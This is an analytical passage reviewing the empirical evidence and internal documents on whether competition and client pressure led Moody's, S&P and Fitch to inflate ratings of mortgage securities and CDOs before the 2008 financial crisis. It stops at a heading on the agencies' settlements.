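In 2006, investors demanded a yield spread about 13% higher on AAA tranches from an issuer with 10% of the market than on those from a very small issuer. The spread, which is the extra yield over a benchmark interest rate, averaged 147 basis points, so the difference was about 19 basis points, or $1.9 million a year on $1 billion of notes. Comparing each issuer with itself gave a difference of about 10%. Lower-rated tranches showed a similar pattern, and there was no significant difference outside the boom years.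 The higher spreads make it unlikely that large issuers had bigger AAA tranches because their loans were safer.

Investors also seem to have known about ratings shopping. On tranches rated below AAA, they demanded yield spreads about 7% higher for those with one rating, and about 5% higher for those with two, than for those with three. Large issuers' tranches were more likely to have only one rating. Among tranches with more than one, the agencies disagreed on 14% of large issuers' tranches and 21% of small issuers' in 2004 to 2006, which is consistent with large issuers more often leaving out the lowest rating.

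Large issuers' securities later lost more value. Among tranches sold from 2004 to 2006, the median loss by April 2009 was 54% for large issuers and 37% for small ones. With statistical controls, the gap was about ten percentage points for AAA tranches and 11 for the others, although the AAA result did not hold in comparisons within the same issuer. The price data cover only 9,299 tranches, mostly from larger deals.

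The extra yield was small compared with these falls. An extra 19 basis points a year over the average tranche's 5.6-year life adds up to about one percentage point, a tenth of the later gap in AAA prices. Investors may have noticed the problem but thought a crash very unlikely. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) found preliminary evidence that investors relied on ratings too much. Prices followed ratings closely even after controlling for detailed loan data, but the part of the ratings that these data did not explain was much less useful for predicting defaults. So investors probably discounted some ratings, but by too little.

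These results are the best evidence from home mortgages that client power affected ratings, but they don't prove that agencies did favours for large clients. A large issuer submits many deals to the agencies and can learn which risky loans an agency's model rates as safe. Its tranches would then be riskier than their ratings implied, even if the agency applied the same rules to everyone. All six of the largest issuers of 2006 also failed in the crisis, which may have depressed the prices of their securities for reasons unrelated to the original ratings.

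### Fitch's market share and commercial mortgages

Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) allow a more direct test of competition, because Fitch's share of this market rose and fell over short periods. *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen 2011) studied about $645 billion of CMBS issued between 2001 and 2007. An issuer heard how much subordination each of the three large agencies would require, then hired two or three of them and made the AAA tranche small enough to satisfy the strictest of those it hired. If Moody's required 14%, Fitch 15% and S&P 16%, an issuer that hired only Moody's and Fitch could sell the deal with 15% subordination.

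Before setting subordination, each agency made its own estimates of the properties' income and value. Cohen collected these estimates from more than 750 reports that the agencies had written for investors. Lenders consistently reported that the loans were about 70% of the properties' value, but by 2006 and 2007 the agencies put the figure above 100%.

Despite this, AAA subordination fell until the end of 2004 and then stayed around 12%. The agencies also responded less to risk. From 2001 to 2003, a rise of one percentage point in the lenders' loan-to-value figure was associated with about 0.46 points more subordination, compared with less than 0.1 points by 2006 and 2007. *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009* finds that the loans' characteristics changed little, so the loans had not become safer. The agencies could, however, have become more relaxed because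 CMBS had performed well.

Cohen measured competition by the share of recent deals that Fitch had rated. In 2004 and 2005, a ten-percentage-point rise in this share was associated with about 0.3 percentage points less AAA subordination on the next deals. The effect was slightly smaller in 2006 and 2007, and there was none from 2001 to 2003. Deals rated by Fitch and one other agency also had about half a percentage point less subordination than deals rated by Moody's and S&P, which suggests that issuers chose Fitch when it let them sell a larger AAA tranche.

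These effects are much too small to explain the whole decline in standards. Fitch's average share rose from about 57% in 2004 and 2005 to 65% in 2006 and 2007, which implies that subordination fell by only about 0.2 points. The effect also appears only in the later years, after most of the decline had happened. In the early years, subordination was about one point lower when Moody's had the smallest share of the three, so pressure on Moody's may have mattered more then.

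Cause and effect could also run the other way. If Fitch loosened its standards, it would win more deals, and subordination would then be lower after periods when its share was high. Cohen finds that Fitch's share varied partly because some banks preferred Fitch and the mix of banks selling deals changed, but this does not rule out reverse causation. Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, added an estimate of the probability that an issuer would hire Fitch for each deal. Subordination was lower when this probability was higher, and also when Fitch's overall market share was higher.

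Cohen acknowledges that none of this separates catering from shopping. A stronger Fitch could push Moody's and S&P to ask for less protection (catering) or give issuers a third honest opinion to choose from (shopping). Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, tries to separate the two by modeling the market as an auction in which each agency's bid is the standard it requires for a AAA rating. In Chu's model, both shopping among the bids and strategic bidding by the agencies bias the published ratings.

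### The same grade in different markets

Moody's and S&P said that a grade meant the same thing for every kind of bond. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund tested this in *Credit ratings across asset classes* (2017), using Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The journal that published the study, the Review of Finance, gives these results:

| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy in ranking bonds by default risk (0 = random) |
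|---|---|---|
| Municipal | 0% | 0.44 |
| National governments | 0% | 0.36 |
| Companies | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial institutions | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

The default rates cover five years, and the municipal figure comes from a sample. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes simulations in which a bank that held structured bonds, but expected them to default no more often than corporate bonds with the same rating, lost an average of 99% of its capital.

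Cornaggia and colleagues argue that rating errors were linked to how much revenue each type of bond generated. Structured finance was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and had the most generous ratings, while public finance brought in the least and had strict ratings. They reject ratings shopping for hard-to-judge bonds as the explanation, because municipal and government bonds are also hard to judge. They also doubt that the cause was investors wanting high ratings for regulatory reasons, since that should have inflated every kind of rating all the time.

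The differences in default rates are too large to dismiss, but the evidence linking them to revenue comes from only a few bond types and one agency. Losses on structured securities are also concentrated in severe downturns, and the data end just after one. The researchers control for when each bond was issued, but they too attribute the pattern partly to differences in underlying risk. Even if revenue did influence Moody's, a monopolist would have had the same reason to favour its most profitable product. The comparison is better evidence of client power than of competition itself, because issuers of structured securities, unlike most corporate issuers, could block an unwelcome rating.

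## Ratings of collateralized debt obligations

CDO ratings failed even more badly than the ratings of mortgage securities, but there is better evidence of how the agencies reached them. Researchers have obtained many of the inputs to the agencies' models, so they can compare the size of the AAA tranche that a model supported with the size the agency approved. S&P usually approved more than its model supported. Both S&P and Moody's tended to exceed their own models by more when the other's analysis was more generous. This is the most direct evidence that the agencies catered to issuers before the crisis.

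### How the models determined the AAA share

A CDO's rating depended mainly on the default probabilities of the assets in the pool and the correlations between their defaults. The agencies took the probabilities largely from the assets' existing ratings. For the correlations, an agency sorted the assets by sector and applied standard values within and between sectors.

The two main agencies then used different methods, as Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) explain in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* Moody's replaced the real pool with a smaller number of imaginary assets that default independently of each other. It called this number the diversity score. A pool of 100 bonds might have a diversity score of 20, or only 10 if the bonds were more strongly correlated. If *D* is the diversity score and *p* the default probability, the probability of exactly *j* defaults is

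*P*(*j*) = [*D*! ÷ (*j*! × (*D* − *j*)!)] × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ᴰ⁻ʲ

Moody's used these probabilities to calculate the tranche's expected loss, which determined the rating.

S&P simulated the values of the assets many times, using its assumed correlations, to find how often the pool would reach each level of defaults. The main result was the scenario default rate, which for a AAA rating is the level of defaults that the pool should exceed no more often than a AAA corporate bond defaults. A separate analysis of the deal's cash flows gave each tranche's break-even default rate, the highest level of defaults at which the tranche would still pay its holders in full. A tranche qualified for AAA if its break-even rate was higher than the scenario default rate.

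The invented figures below use Moody's imaginary assets but a simpler rule, under which the AAA tranche can have at most a 0.1% chance of losing money. They assume that investors recover 40% of the value of each asset that defaults.

| Default probability | Diversity score | Defaults the AAA tranche must withstand | Loss on the pool | AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 35% | 21% | 79% |
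| 10% | 10 | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 15% | 20 | 45% | 27% | 73% |
| 15% | 10 | 60% | 36% | 64% |

Two honest agencies could therefore support AAA tranches of very different sizes for the same pool. If one used the assumptions in the first row and the other used those in the last, their AAA tranches would differ by 15 percentage points.

### AAA tranches larger than the model supported

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs using data from S&P. They calculated the AAA share that S&P's model supported as 100% minus the scenario default rate, so a rate of 30% meant the model supported a AAA tranche of 70%.

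Researchers built a simple version of S&P's model to check that the model was reasonable. They used only the number of assets in each pool, the assets' average default probability, correlation and maturity, and an assumed recovery rate of 40%. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with S&P's, although S&P's model supported slightly larger AAA tranches, averaging 63% of the deal compared with 58% in the simple version. They concluded that S&P's model itself was fairly conventional.

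S&P's ratings differed more from its model's results than those results did from a simple copy of the model. In Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft, S&P approved an average of 75.5% of a CDO as AAA, compared with 63.4% under its model. They call this difference of 12.1 percentage points the adjustment. On a $1 billion CDO, it amounts to $121 million of extra AAA notes. S&P adjusted upwards in 84% of deals, and the average adjustment grew each year after 2004, reaching 18.2 points in 2007.

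S&P exceeded the AAA share supported by the model most for the riskiest pools. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the smallest AAA tranches, it supported 42.6% of the deal on average, but S&P approved 69.4%. In the fifth where it supported the largest, S&P approved 85.3%, almost exactly what the model supported.

There could be good reasons for such adjustments. The agencies said their rating committees also considered factors outside the model, such as the skill of the CDO's manager and any insurance on the notes. But the manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. The model's figure also leaves out the protection provided by a deal's cash flows, which S&P assessed separately. If that protection explained the adjustments, they should have been larger in deals whose break-even default rate was further above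 the scenario default rate, but they were smaller in the 408 deals with the necessary data.

CDOs with larger adjustments also had more severe downgrades by July 2009. After controlling for deal type, year, and other factors, an adjustment ten percentage points larger was associated with roughly 20% higher odds of a more severe downgrade.

Adjustments to the model's results cannot explain why CDOs of mortgage securities did so much worse than other kinds. CDOs backed by corporate loans had an average adjustment of 16.0 points, and 30% of their AAA tranches had lost that rating by July 2009. CDOs of asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities, had an average adjustment of only 8.1 points, but 79% of their AAA tranches had lost the rating. Errors in the model's inputs probably mattered more for these deals than the adjustments did.

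Griffin and Tang found a second departure from S&P's stated standards. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA CDOs met only the default standard that S&P had published for AA ratings. The looser standard added about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA tranche. From about April 2007, S&P applied the published standard to new deals but kept using the looser one to monitor old deals, and Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. With both departures taken into account, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

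These findings show that S&P published higher grades than its own model supported, as the catering theory predicts, but not that competition was the reason. The data come from one agency, and its adjustments were about the same size whether or not other agencies had also rated the deal. This similarity is not strong evidence against catering, since a bank can threaten to switch agencies even when only one is rating the deal.

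### Two departments using the same model

The inputs to the model also depended on who chose them. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two S&P departments that used the same rating model. The ratings department dealt with the banks and set the initial ratings. The surveillance department monitored the deals afterwards and had less contact with clients.

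Griffin and Tang looked at 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the initial rating. On average, the surveillance department assumed correlations about 15% higher and rated the assets in the pool about a third of a notch lower. It rated the assets at least one notch lower in 37% of deals and at least one notch higher in only 10%. As a result, the average scenario default rate rose by 1.6 percentage points from 32.5%.

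This small average change mattered because many deals had barely qualified for their ratings. Under the surveillance department's assumptions, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer passed the key test, which required a break-even rate above the scenario default rate. S&P had not downgraded these tranches by the time of the first surveillance report. The surveillance reports gave no break-even rates, so Griffin and Tang used those from the initial rating. If the break-even rates had fallen as the pools got worse, more tranches would have failed.

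Changes in the pools do not seem to explain the differences between the two reports. Managers often finished buying assets after the initial rating and could have bought riskier ones than planned, but the differences were just as clear for pools that were already complete or nearly so. They also appeared before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007, and the gap in correlations was similar whether the surveillance report came within three months or later. CDOs whose modelled risk increased the most between the two reports had deeper downgrades later, so the surveillance department's assumptions seem to have been more accurate.

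The comparison supports the view that contact with clients made analysts more generous. It is weaker evidence about the effects of competition, because the ratings department of an agency without rivals might have made the same choices.

### Whether two AAA ratings meant a safer deal

Griffin and colleagues had data on both Moody's and S&P, so they could test catering against shopping. They began with 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, whose AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P both rated about 85% of these tranches by value. When both rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed 96% of the time.

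Investors demanded yields four to five basis points higher on AAA tranches when only one of the two agencies had rated the deal. The average deal had $547 million of AAA notes, so an extra four basis points a year would add about $1.5 million in interest over seven years. S&P usually charged about $500,000 to rate a deal of this size, so a bank had good reason to want ratings from both agencies.

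Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs rated by only Moody's or only S&P had 72% lower odds of an event of default than those that both had rated in full agreement, after adjusting for the type of collateral and year of issue. Adjusting for yields at issue as well reduced the difference to 63%. An event of default occurs when a deal breaks a condition in its own documents, for example by missing an interest payment or failing a test of its interest coverage. The agencies do not decide whether one has happened. The finding is the opposite of what would be expected if issuers merely shopped among honest agencies, because deals with two AAA ratings should then be safer.

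The results for downgrades were less consistent. A CDO that S&P rated without Moody's had about half the odds of a deeper downgrade by S&P. For deals that Moody's rated without S&P, the difference was not significant after controlling for yields. The gap in events of default came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. Earlier deals with two ratings did about as well as those with one, or slightly better.

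The worse performance of CDOs with two ratings is good evidence against shopping as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for catering. Only about 11% of the deals had a single rating, and they may have differed from the others in ways that the controls missed. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks may have sought two ratings for their weakest deals, or sold dual-rated deals to less sophisticated investors. Owlett (2016), in a student thesis, repeated the test on CDOs issued after the crisis and found the opposite pattern, with fewer downgrades among deals with two ratings than among those with one.

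### How each agency responded to the other's model

The more important test uses 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions. For the same pool, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.2%. Griffin and colleagues ran both sets of assumptions through their copy of S&P's model, and the resulting AAA tranche sizes differed by an average of six percentage points, or $60 million on a $1 billion deal. Their introduction gives the difference as 10.5% because it expresses the same gap as a share of the average scenario default rate. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of deals.

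Despite this disagreement, the agencies usually approved identical AAA tranches, so at least one of them must often have departed from its own model. Each agency had set its rules for judging collateral before it saw a particular deal, so the gap between the two models measures competitive pressure independently of how either agency wanted to treat that deal.

Suppose S&P's model supports a AAA tranche of 70% of a deal and Moody's supports 80%. If S&P keeps to its standards, Moody's figure should not affect how much S&P adjusts its own. If S&P caters to the bank, it should add more than it would if Moody's model also supported 70%. The table shows the estimated responses, controlling for the deal's risk, type and year.

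| Difference between the models | S&P's response | Moody's response |
|---|---|---|
| Other agency's model supports 10 points more AAA | Adds 7.0 points | Adds 3.5 points |
| Other agency's model supports 10 points less AAA | Takes off 4.0 points | Takes off 1.1 points (not statistically significant) |

S&P and Moody's did not discuss deals with each other, but a bank could selectively tell one agency about the other's preliminary views. S&P's larger response makes sense because its assumptions were more often the stricter ones, so it had more to lose by insisting on them.

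The second row is harder to explain by catering. An agency has a reason to loosen its standards when a rival is more lenient, but no obvious reason to tighten them when the rival is stricter. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks often designed the AAA tranche to fit Moody's model. If Moody's model supported 79% and S&P's supported 85%, the bank might sell a tranche of 80%, and S&P would appear to have cut five points from its model's figure. Consistent with this, the final AAA shares differed from Moody's model by 6.5 points on average and from S&P's by 8.4.

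S&P might also have had honest reasons for its adjustments. It may have known things about the collateral that Moody's assumptions reflected but S&P's own model left out. In that case, S&P would have moved its ratings towards Moody's whether Moody's was stricter or more lenient. When Griffin and colleagues compared only the assumptions about collateral, S&P's adjustments did follow Moody's about equally in both directions. Moody's responded to S&P's assumptions only when they were more lenient, as the catering theory predicts.

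Part of the relationship between an agency's adjustments and the gap between the two agencies' models is also arithmetic. Suppose banks always sell 80% of a deal as AAA, whatever the pool, and Moody's model always supports 78%. If S&P's model supports 70% for one deal and 75% for another, S&P's adjustments are ten and five points, and the gaps between the models are eight and three. The larger adjustment goes with the larger gap even though S&P has ignored Moody's. Griffin and colleagues control for S&P's scenario default rate, which largely deals with this problem in the S&P results. It remains a concern for the Moody's results, because Moody's did not publish its model's output, and Griffin and colleagues had to reconstruct it with no way to check it.

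Matching Moody's also explains only part of S&P's generosity. In the simplest version of the analysis, S&P added about 4.6 points even when the two models agreed. The sample leaves out 449 CDOs for which Moody's reported a newer measure of correlation. These may include many of the deals that failed worst, since Moody's adopted a new method for CDOs of asset-backed securities in 2004.

### Why later downgrades count against innocent reasons

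Griffin and colleagues used what happened after the sale to check whether the adjustments were justified. S&P might, for example, add ten points to a AAA tranche because the manager is unusually skilled. If S&P is right, the deal should do at least as well as others with the same rating, and S&P should still account for the manager's skill when it reviews the rating. If S&P adds the ten points only to match Moody's, the deal is riskier than its rating implies, and S&P has less reason to keep matching Moody's once the bank has sold the notes.

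They found that larger adjustments went with deeper downgrades by June 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment roughly doubled the odds of a deeper downgrade by S&P, and the same increase for Moody's raised the odds by 32% to 42%. The extra AAA therefore does not seem to have reflected useful information about the deals.

Where S&P had originally judged the collateral to be riskier than Moody's did, it also later cut the rating by more notches than Moody's did. With controls for both agencies' adjustments, a one standard deviation increase in this disagreement raised the odds of a larger cut by S&P by 76%. The effect had the same direction but was not significant in one version without controls for the dates of mass downgrades. This suggests that each agency set aside its own view of the risk in its initial rating and returned to that view during the crisis.

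An honest mistake could explain the first result. An analyst who overestimated a manager's skill would also have approved too large a AAA tranche, and the agency would have had to downgrade it later. But this does not explain why the mistakes were larger when the other agency's model was more generous. An honest analyst might take another agency's view as evidence, but both agencies claimed to rate independently. The agencies made adjustments that followed a competitor, then returned to their original view when they downgraded. This pattern fits catering better than the alternatives, though Griffin and colleagues say that they cannot entirely rule out other interpretations.

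The study's evidence bears more directly on competition than the evidence on large mortgage issuers. A monopolist might inflate ratings to please a client, but it would have no competitor's model to match. But the same two agencies competed throughout the period, so the study cannot show whether adding a third or fourth agency would have inflated ratings further.

Investors do not seem to have noticed the adjustments. Yields at issuance were no higher on CDOs with larger adjustments, or on those where the agencies' assumptions differed more. By contrast, buyers of mortgage securities demanded somewhat higher yields from large issuers. If investors could not detect inflated CDO ratings, they posed little threat to the agencies until the deals began to fail.

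### Single ratings on the securities inside CDOs

The evidence for ratings shopping is stronger for the securities that CDOs bought. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches, mostly backed by home loans, in the pools of 534 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. After controls for type and date of issue, tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than those with three. Among tranches originally rated AAA, the difference was 13.8 percentage points. Tranches that only S&P had rated were the most likely to be downgraded, although this did not hold among AAA tranches.

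This is what one would expect if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions, and a case from 2005 suggests how they could have done so. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which allowed issuers to sell larger AAA tranches than other agencies might have accepted. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for possible rating changes, and 14 of those deals had ratings only from S&P. Mark Adelson, head of structured finance research at Nomura Securities, thought the issuers had probably shopped for the lenient rating.

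Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that ratings shopping had caused the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings. They also noted that a second rating might not protect investors. If a bank can threaten to drop either agency, both may accept lenient standards and rate the deal together.

Their results differ from those of Griffin and colleagues partly because they studied the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and partly because their data end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. When Griffin and colleagues repeated their analysis using only CDOs of asset-backed securities, they still found that deals with one rating generally did better, though the difference in events of default was only borderline significant after they controlled for yields. Shopping may have mattered more for the underlying securities, and catering more for the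 CDOs built from them.

The securities inside CDOs were not a random sample either. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) compared the asset-backed securities in 528 CDOs with similar securities that no CDO in its data had bought. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary of the research, the mortgage securities that went into CDOs did worse than the others.

This could have made CDO ratings too high even if the agencies followed their models exactly. Suppose the securities with a given grade have an average default probability of 10%, but a bank fills its CDO with the riskier ones, whose true probability is 15%. An agency that relies on the grade will assume 10%. With a diversity score of 20, the AAA tranche in the earlier example would be 79%, although the true risk supports only 73%. Banks had a motive to do this, because riskier securities paid more interest than safer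 ones with the same grade. Banks could have done this even if only one agency had rated CDOs, as long as it relied on the existing grades.

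## Testimony, internal messages and legal settlements

Deal data can show that S&P approved larger AAA tranches when Moody's model was more generous, but not the motives of the people who approved them. Government investigators later obtained emails, committee minutes and testimony from inside the agencies. This evidence leaves little doubt that managers at Moody's and S&P knew strict criteria lost them business, and that this influenced some of their criteria. It is much less useful for judging how often criteria were influenced in this way.

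### The SEC's examination in 2008

The SEC (2008) examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch for ten months and found that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. The agencies also didn't always record why they had departed from their models, which makes it hard to tell a justified adjustment from a favour to a client.

Some of the problems came from overwork. At two agencies, CDO staff did not grow as fast as the number of deals, and two agencies issued some ratings before resolving questions raised in the analysis, according to the trade-press article *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*. Christopher Cox, then SEC chairman, mainly blamed the surge in the number and complexity of deals. An agency without competitors could have made the same mistakes in a boom.

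Other messages directly linked rating criteria to lost business. *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*, a post on the law blog SEC Actions, reproduces two. One writer asked whether a decision about rating principal and interest separately would lose the agency any business, "and if so, how much?" Another arranged a meeting about adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". The SEC did not name the agency, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later listed the second message among S&P's emails from August 2004.

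In the most famous message, from April 2007, an analyst wrote that her firm's method captured less than half of a deal's risk, but that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies*. HousingWire identified the people in the exchange as S&P staff. Their messages are evidence that analysts rated deals they distrusted, but they don't show whether the analysts feared losing the deal to Moody's or worked for a busy agency that wanted the fee.

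### Former managers at Moody's

The staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gives background but makes no finding about motives. It suggests that inflated ratings "may have contributed" to the crisis by increasing demand for risky mortgages and letting banks hold less capital. Witnesses gave evidence about motives at the Commission's hearing in June 2010.

For most of 2007, Eric Kolchinsky ran the Moody's business that rated CDOs of subprime debt. According to the Associated Press (2010), he blamed a "factory mentality" in which managers pressed employees with too few resources to rate as many deals as possible to increase market share. *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P* (Barr, 2010) reports that Gary Witt, another former managing director, testified that the company's leaders were too absorbed in competing with S&P for market share to notice the biggest challenge facing Moody's.

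Mark Froeba, a lawyer who had worked at Moody's, concluded that managers "deliberately engineered a change to its culture" so that rating analysis would never endanger market share or revenue (quoted in *Moody's Business*, on the blog New Economic Perspectives, 2010).

Eric Kolchinsky had a grievance against Moody's. He told a Senate hearing, published as *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), that the company had suspended him after he warned its compliance staff of a possible violation of securities law. He later sued Moody's on the government's behalf, in a type of case that can entitle a whistleblower to a share of any money recovered. But in his testimony to a House committee, he said he still considered Moody's "a good company". He also attributed the crisis mainly to pay that rewarded quantity throughout the financial system, from mortgage brokers to CDO bankers, a broader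 complaint than competition between rating agencies.

Witt had less obvious reason to be hostile to Moody's. By the time he testified, he was teaching full-time at Temple University and had no connection with the company, according to *Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010). The witnesses agree that market share preoccupied Moody's managers. But this doesn't prove that the managers changed a rating to protect it, and documents about particular decisions are more useful for establishing that.

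### S&P's lost mandate and delayed model

The Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, blamed the failure of the ratings on the pursuit of market share, pressure from banks, poor models and a lack of resources. Its exhibits include a May 2004 S&P email about losing a "huge" RMBS deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's. The writer linked the loss to S&P's criteria and considered it unusually significant. S&P had evidently not matched Moody's terms on that deal, so the email is evidence that S&P lost business by being strict, rather than that it decided to loosen its criteria.

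A clearer path from pressure to decision appears in the facts that S&P acknowledged in 2015, which the Justice Department published as *Annex 1* to their settlement. In 2004 S&P was updating CDO Evaluator, the model it used to rate CDOs. The head of its global CDO group set two commercial goals for the update:

- It should have little effect on speculative-grade cash CDOs, which own the bonds or loans in their pools, so that S&P would not lose this business.
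- It should improve investment-grade deals by two or three notches, to raise S&P's share of synthetic CDOs, which take on the risk of bonds through derivatives without owning them.

He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would badly hurt S&P's market share. He also developed a table of default probabilities and told staff to test it with customers, a decision he later said rested partly on business considerations. S&P did not adopt the table.

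S&P planned to release E3, a new version of its CDO model, some time after July 11, 2005. It described E3 to several investment banks beforehand, and one objected. According to an S&P employee's summary of the bank's comments, the existing model gave better results than those of Moody's and Fitch for CDOs of certain lower-rated assets. The bank argued that S&P would lose this advantage with E3 and gain nothing on high-quality pools, where "Moody's and Fitch can do better than E3 already".

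On July 20, the manager who by then ran the CDO group reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release until it found ways to deal with such results. She mentioned the bank's warning about missed business opportunities. S&P did not introduce new criteria for CDOs of corporate debt until December.

This episode is better evidence about competition than the complaints about overwork, because the bank compared S&P's results with its competitors' and S&P responded by delaying the model. Griffin and colleagues used the gap between the agencies' models to measure competitive pressure. The episode also suggests that this gap may understate the effect of competition, because S&P considered its competitors' results when it designed its model.

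### Moody's looser standard for Aaa

Moody's faced a similar problem with synthetic CDOs. Its ratings depended on its published table of expected-loss benchmarks. On March 18, 2004, an internal memo warned that Moody's "may not be able to compete" in synthetic CDOs under its existing Aaa standard, according to facts Moody's acknowledged to the Justice Department in a separate *Annex 1*.

Four weeks later, a committee allowed analysts rating certain synthetic CDOs to use the geometric mean of the limits for Aaa and Aa1, the next grade down. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Under Moody's five-year benchmarks, the limits are $16 and $171 per $1 million, so the new limit would be

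√(16 × 171) ≈ $52 per $1 million

Under Moody's looser limit, an Aaa tranche could have an expected loss more than three times the published limit. The committee recorded in its minutes that the old target's strictness was "a serious business issue for synthetics" and that Moody's would make no formal announcement. Moody's built the looser limit into the rating software it made available to outsiders, but users could not easily have noticed it.

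By 2005, Moody's also allowed the looser limit for cash CDOs. In May 2006, the committee let every structured finance group choose between the published target, the geometric mean and the ordinary average, which would be about $94 in this example. Many issuers and the banks arranging their deals knew about the looser limit for CDOs, but Moody's did not publish it for investors.

The committee also recorded technical reasons for the change in its minutes. Relative to the historical default rates of corporate bonds, the published Aaa target was much stricter than the target for any other grade. The simulation used for these CDOs allowed analysts to estimate losses precisely. These are reasonable arguments for revising the table, but the table dated from 1989, and the committee acted within a month of the warning about lost business. Moody's then spent two years studying a revision, rejected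 it, and continued to publish the stricter target while allowing analysts to use looser ones.

Moody's later practice also weakens the technical defence. In May 2007 it began assuming a higher default probability for Aaa CDO tranches when another CDO held them, because it had rated those tranches under the looser limit. Moody's had given no such warning to investors who owned the same tranches directly.

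The change amounted to only about half a notch, so it cannot explain why most Aaa CDOs of asset-backed securities issued in 2006 later missed payments. It matters more as evidence that Moody's relaxed a standard partly to compete, without telling the investors who relied on it.

The evidence about Moody's correlation assumptions is more mixed. In March 2004 an analyst warned managers that a group of banks would give Moody's no synthetic deals unless it offered "compatible subordinations with S&P's". In February 2005 managers noted that new correlations for asset-backed securities had made Moody's more competitive, although it still required more protection than S&P. In tests, the new approach lowered expected losses on two CDOs of RMBS, barely changed them on another CDO, and raised them on a CDO of other CDOs. The revision's commercial effects pleased managers, but it also had a sound purpose.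 Moody's had asked for better correlation estimates partly because CDO pools were becoming more concentrated.

### Downgrades that S&P postponed

S&P also had commercial reasons to avoid downgrading securities. In November 2006, the head of its RMBS surveillance group sent colleagues a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already amounted to at least a quarter of the protection beneath the lowest-rated tranche.

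In early February 2007 her staff recommended publicly warning of possible downgrades to tranches in about 30 deals and closely monitoring about 20 more deals internally. The proposal on the meeting's agenda was to take further action only after staff had discussed and understood the effect on the structured finance business. Five days later, a committee that included people who rated new deals decided to issue warnings on only 18 tranches from 11 deals.

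S&P announced warnings on 612 subprime tranches on July 10. Until then it kept rating new CDOs backed largely by subprime securities, without changing its criteria to allow for the downgrades its analysts expected.

The account of why S&P waited to downgrade is partly second-hand. After the February decision, the head of surveillance wrote that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives would not let her make the downgrades she wanted because they feared hurting the rating business. Another manager said a colleague had told him that the executive in charge of structured finance had decided to allow only "incremental downgrades".

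If these accounts are right, S&P put its business ahead of accurate ratings. But they are weak evidence that competition was the cause, because a monopolist would also avoid announcements that might stop banks from creating new deals. The episode contrasts with Covitz and Harrison's finding that the agencies did not delay downgrades for their most valuable corporate clients. The corporate bond market had no equivalent to the stream of new CDOs whose ratings depended on those of existing mortgage securities.

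### Moody's diagnosis of its own market

In 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, described the problem much as the economic models do. In a memorandum quoted in *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (Patterson, 2014), he wrote that agencies should ideally compete mainly on the quality of their ratings, then on price and service. But in some sectors, he wrote, agencies lost business by maintaining quality, because issuers chose the agency that required the least protection for the highest grade. He warned that, unchecked, this competition could endanger the whole financial system.

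McDaniel also thought investors gave agencies too little reason to be strict, since those who already owned bonds did not want them downgraded. "It turns out that ratings quality has surprisingly few friends," he wrote. He told Moody's board that the company had safeguards to stop teams from lowering standards to win market share, but that these did not solve the problem. According to another internal message, quoted by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, the combination of bankers' constant lobbying of analysts and Moody's emphasis on market share and profit margins was a risk to the quality of ratings.

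The memorandum is valuable because McDaniel described a weakness in his own business and was not writing for the public. But he wrote it after the mass downgrades had begun, when blaming the market may have been more comfortable than blaming Moody's managers. He had already told the SEC in 2002, though, that new agencies won issuers by offering higher ratings, so his view of competition predates the crisis. Patterson points out that this competition was working from the issuers' point of view.

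Managers elsewhere at Moody's felt similar pressure. Looking back on his experience with corporate bonds, a managing director wrote in October 2007 that Moody's had to maintain its market share "or we cease to be relevant", but that its reputation depended on quality. He said the company mostly left its team managers to resolve the dilemma. His message supports Becker and Milbourn's idea that competition affected corporate ratings too, but he did not say anyone had raised a rating because of competition.

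### The settlements with S&P and Moody's

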